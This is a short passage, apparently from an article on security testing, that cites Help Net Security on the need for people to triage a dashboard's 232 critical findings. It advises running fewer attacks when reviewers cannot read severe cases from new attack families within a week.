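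Help Net Security warns that someone still has to decide which of a dashboard's 232 critical findings to fix, which to accept and which are scoring errors, and that people can easily mistake the dashboard itself for security. A leak that nobody has examined stays open, so if the severe cases from new families alone take more than a week to read, the operator should run fewer attacks until the reviewers catch up.
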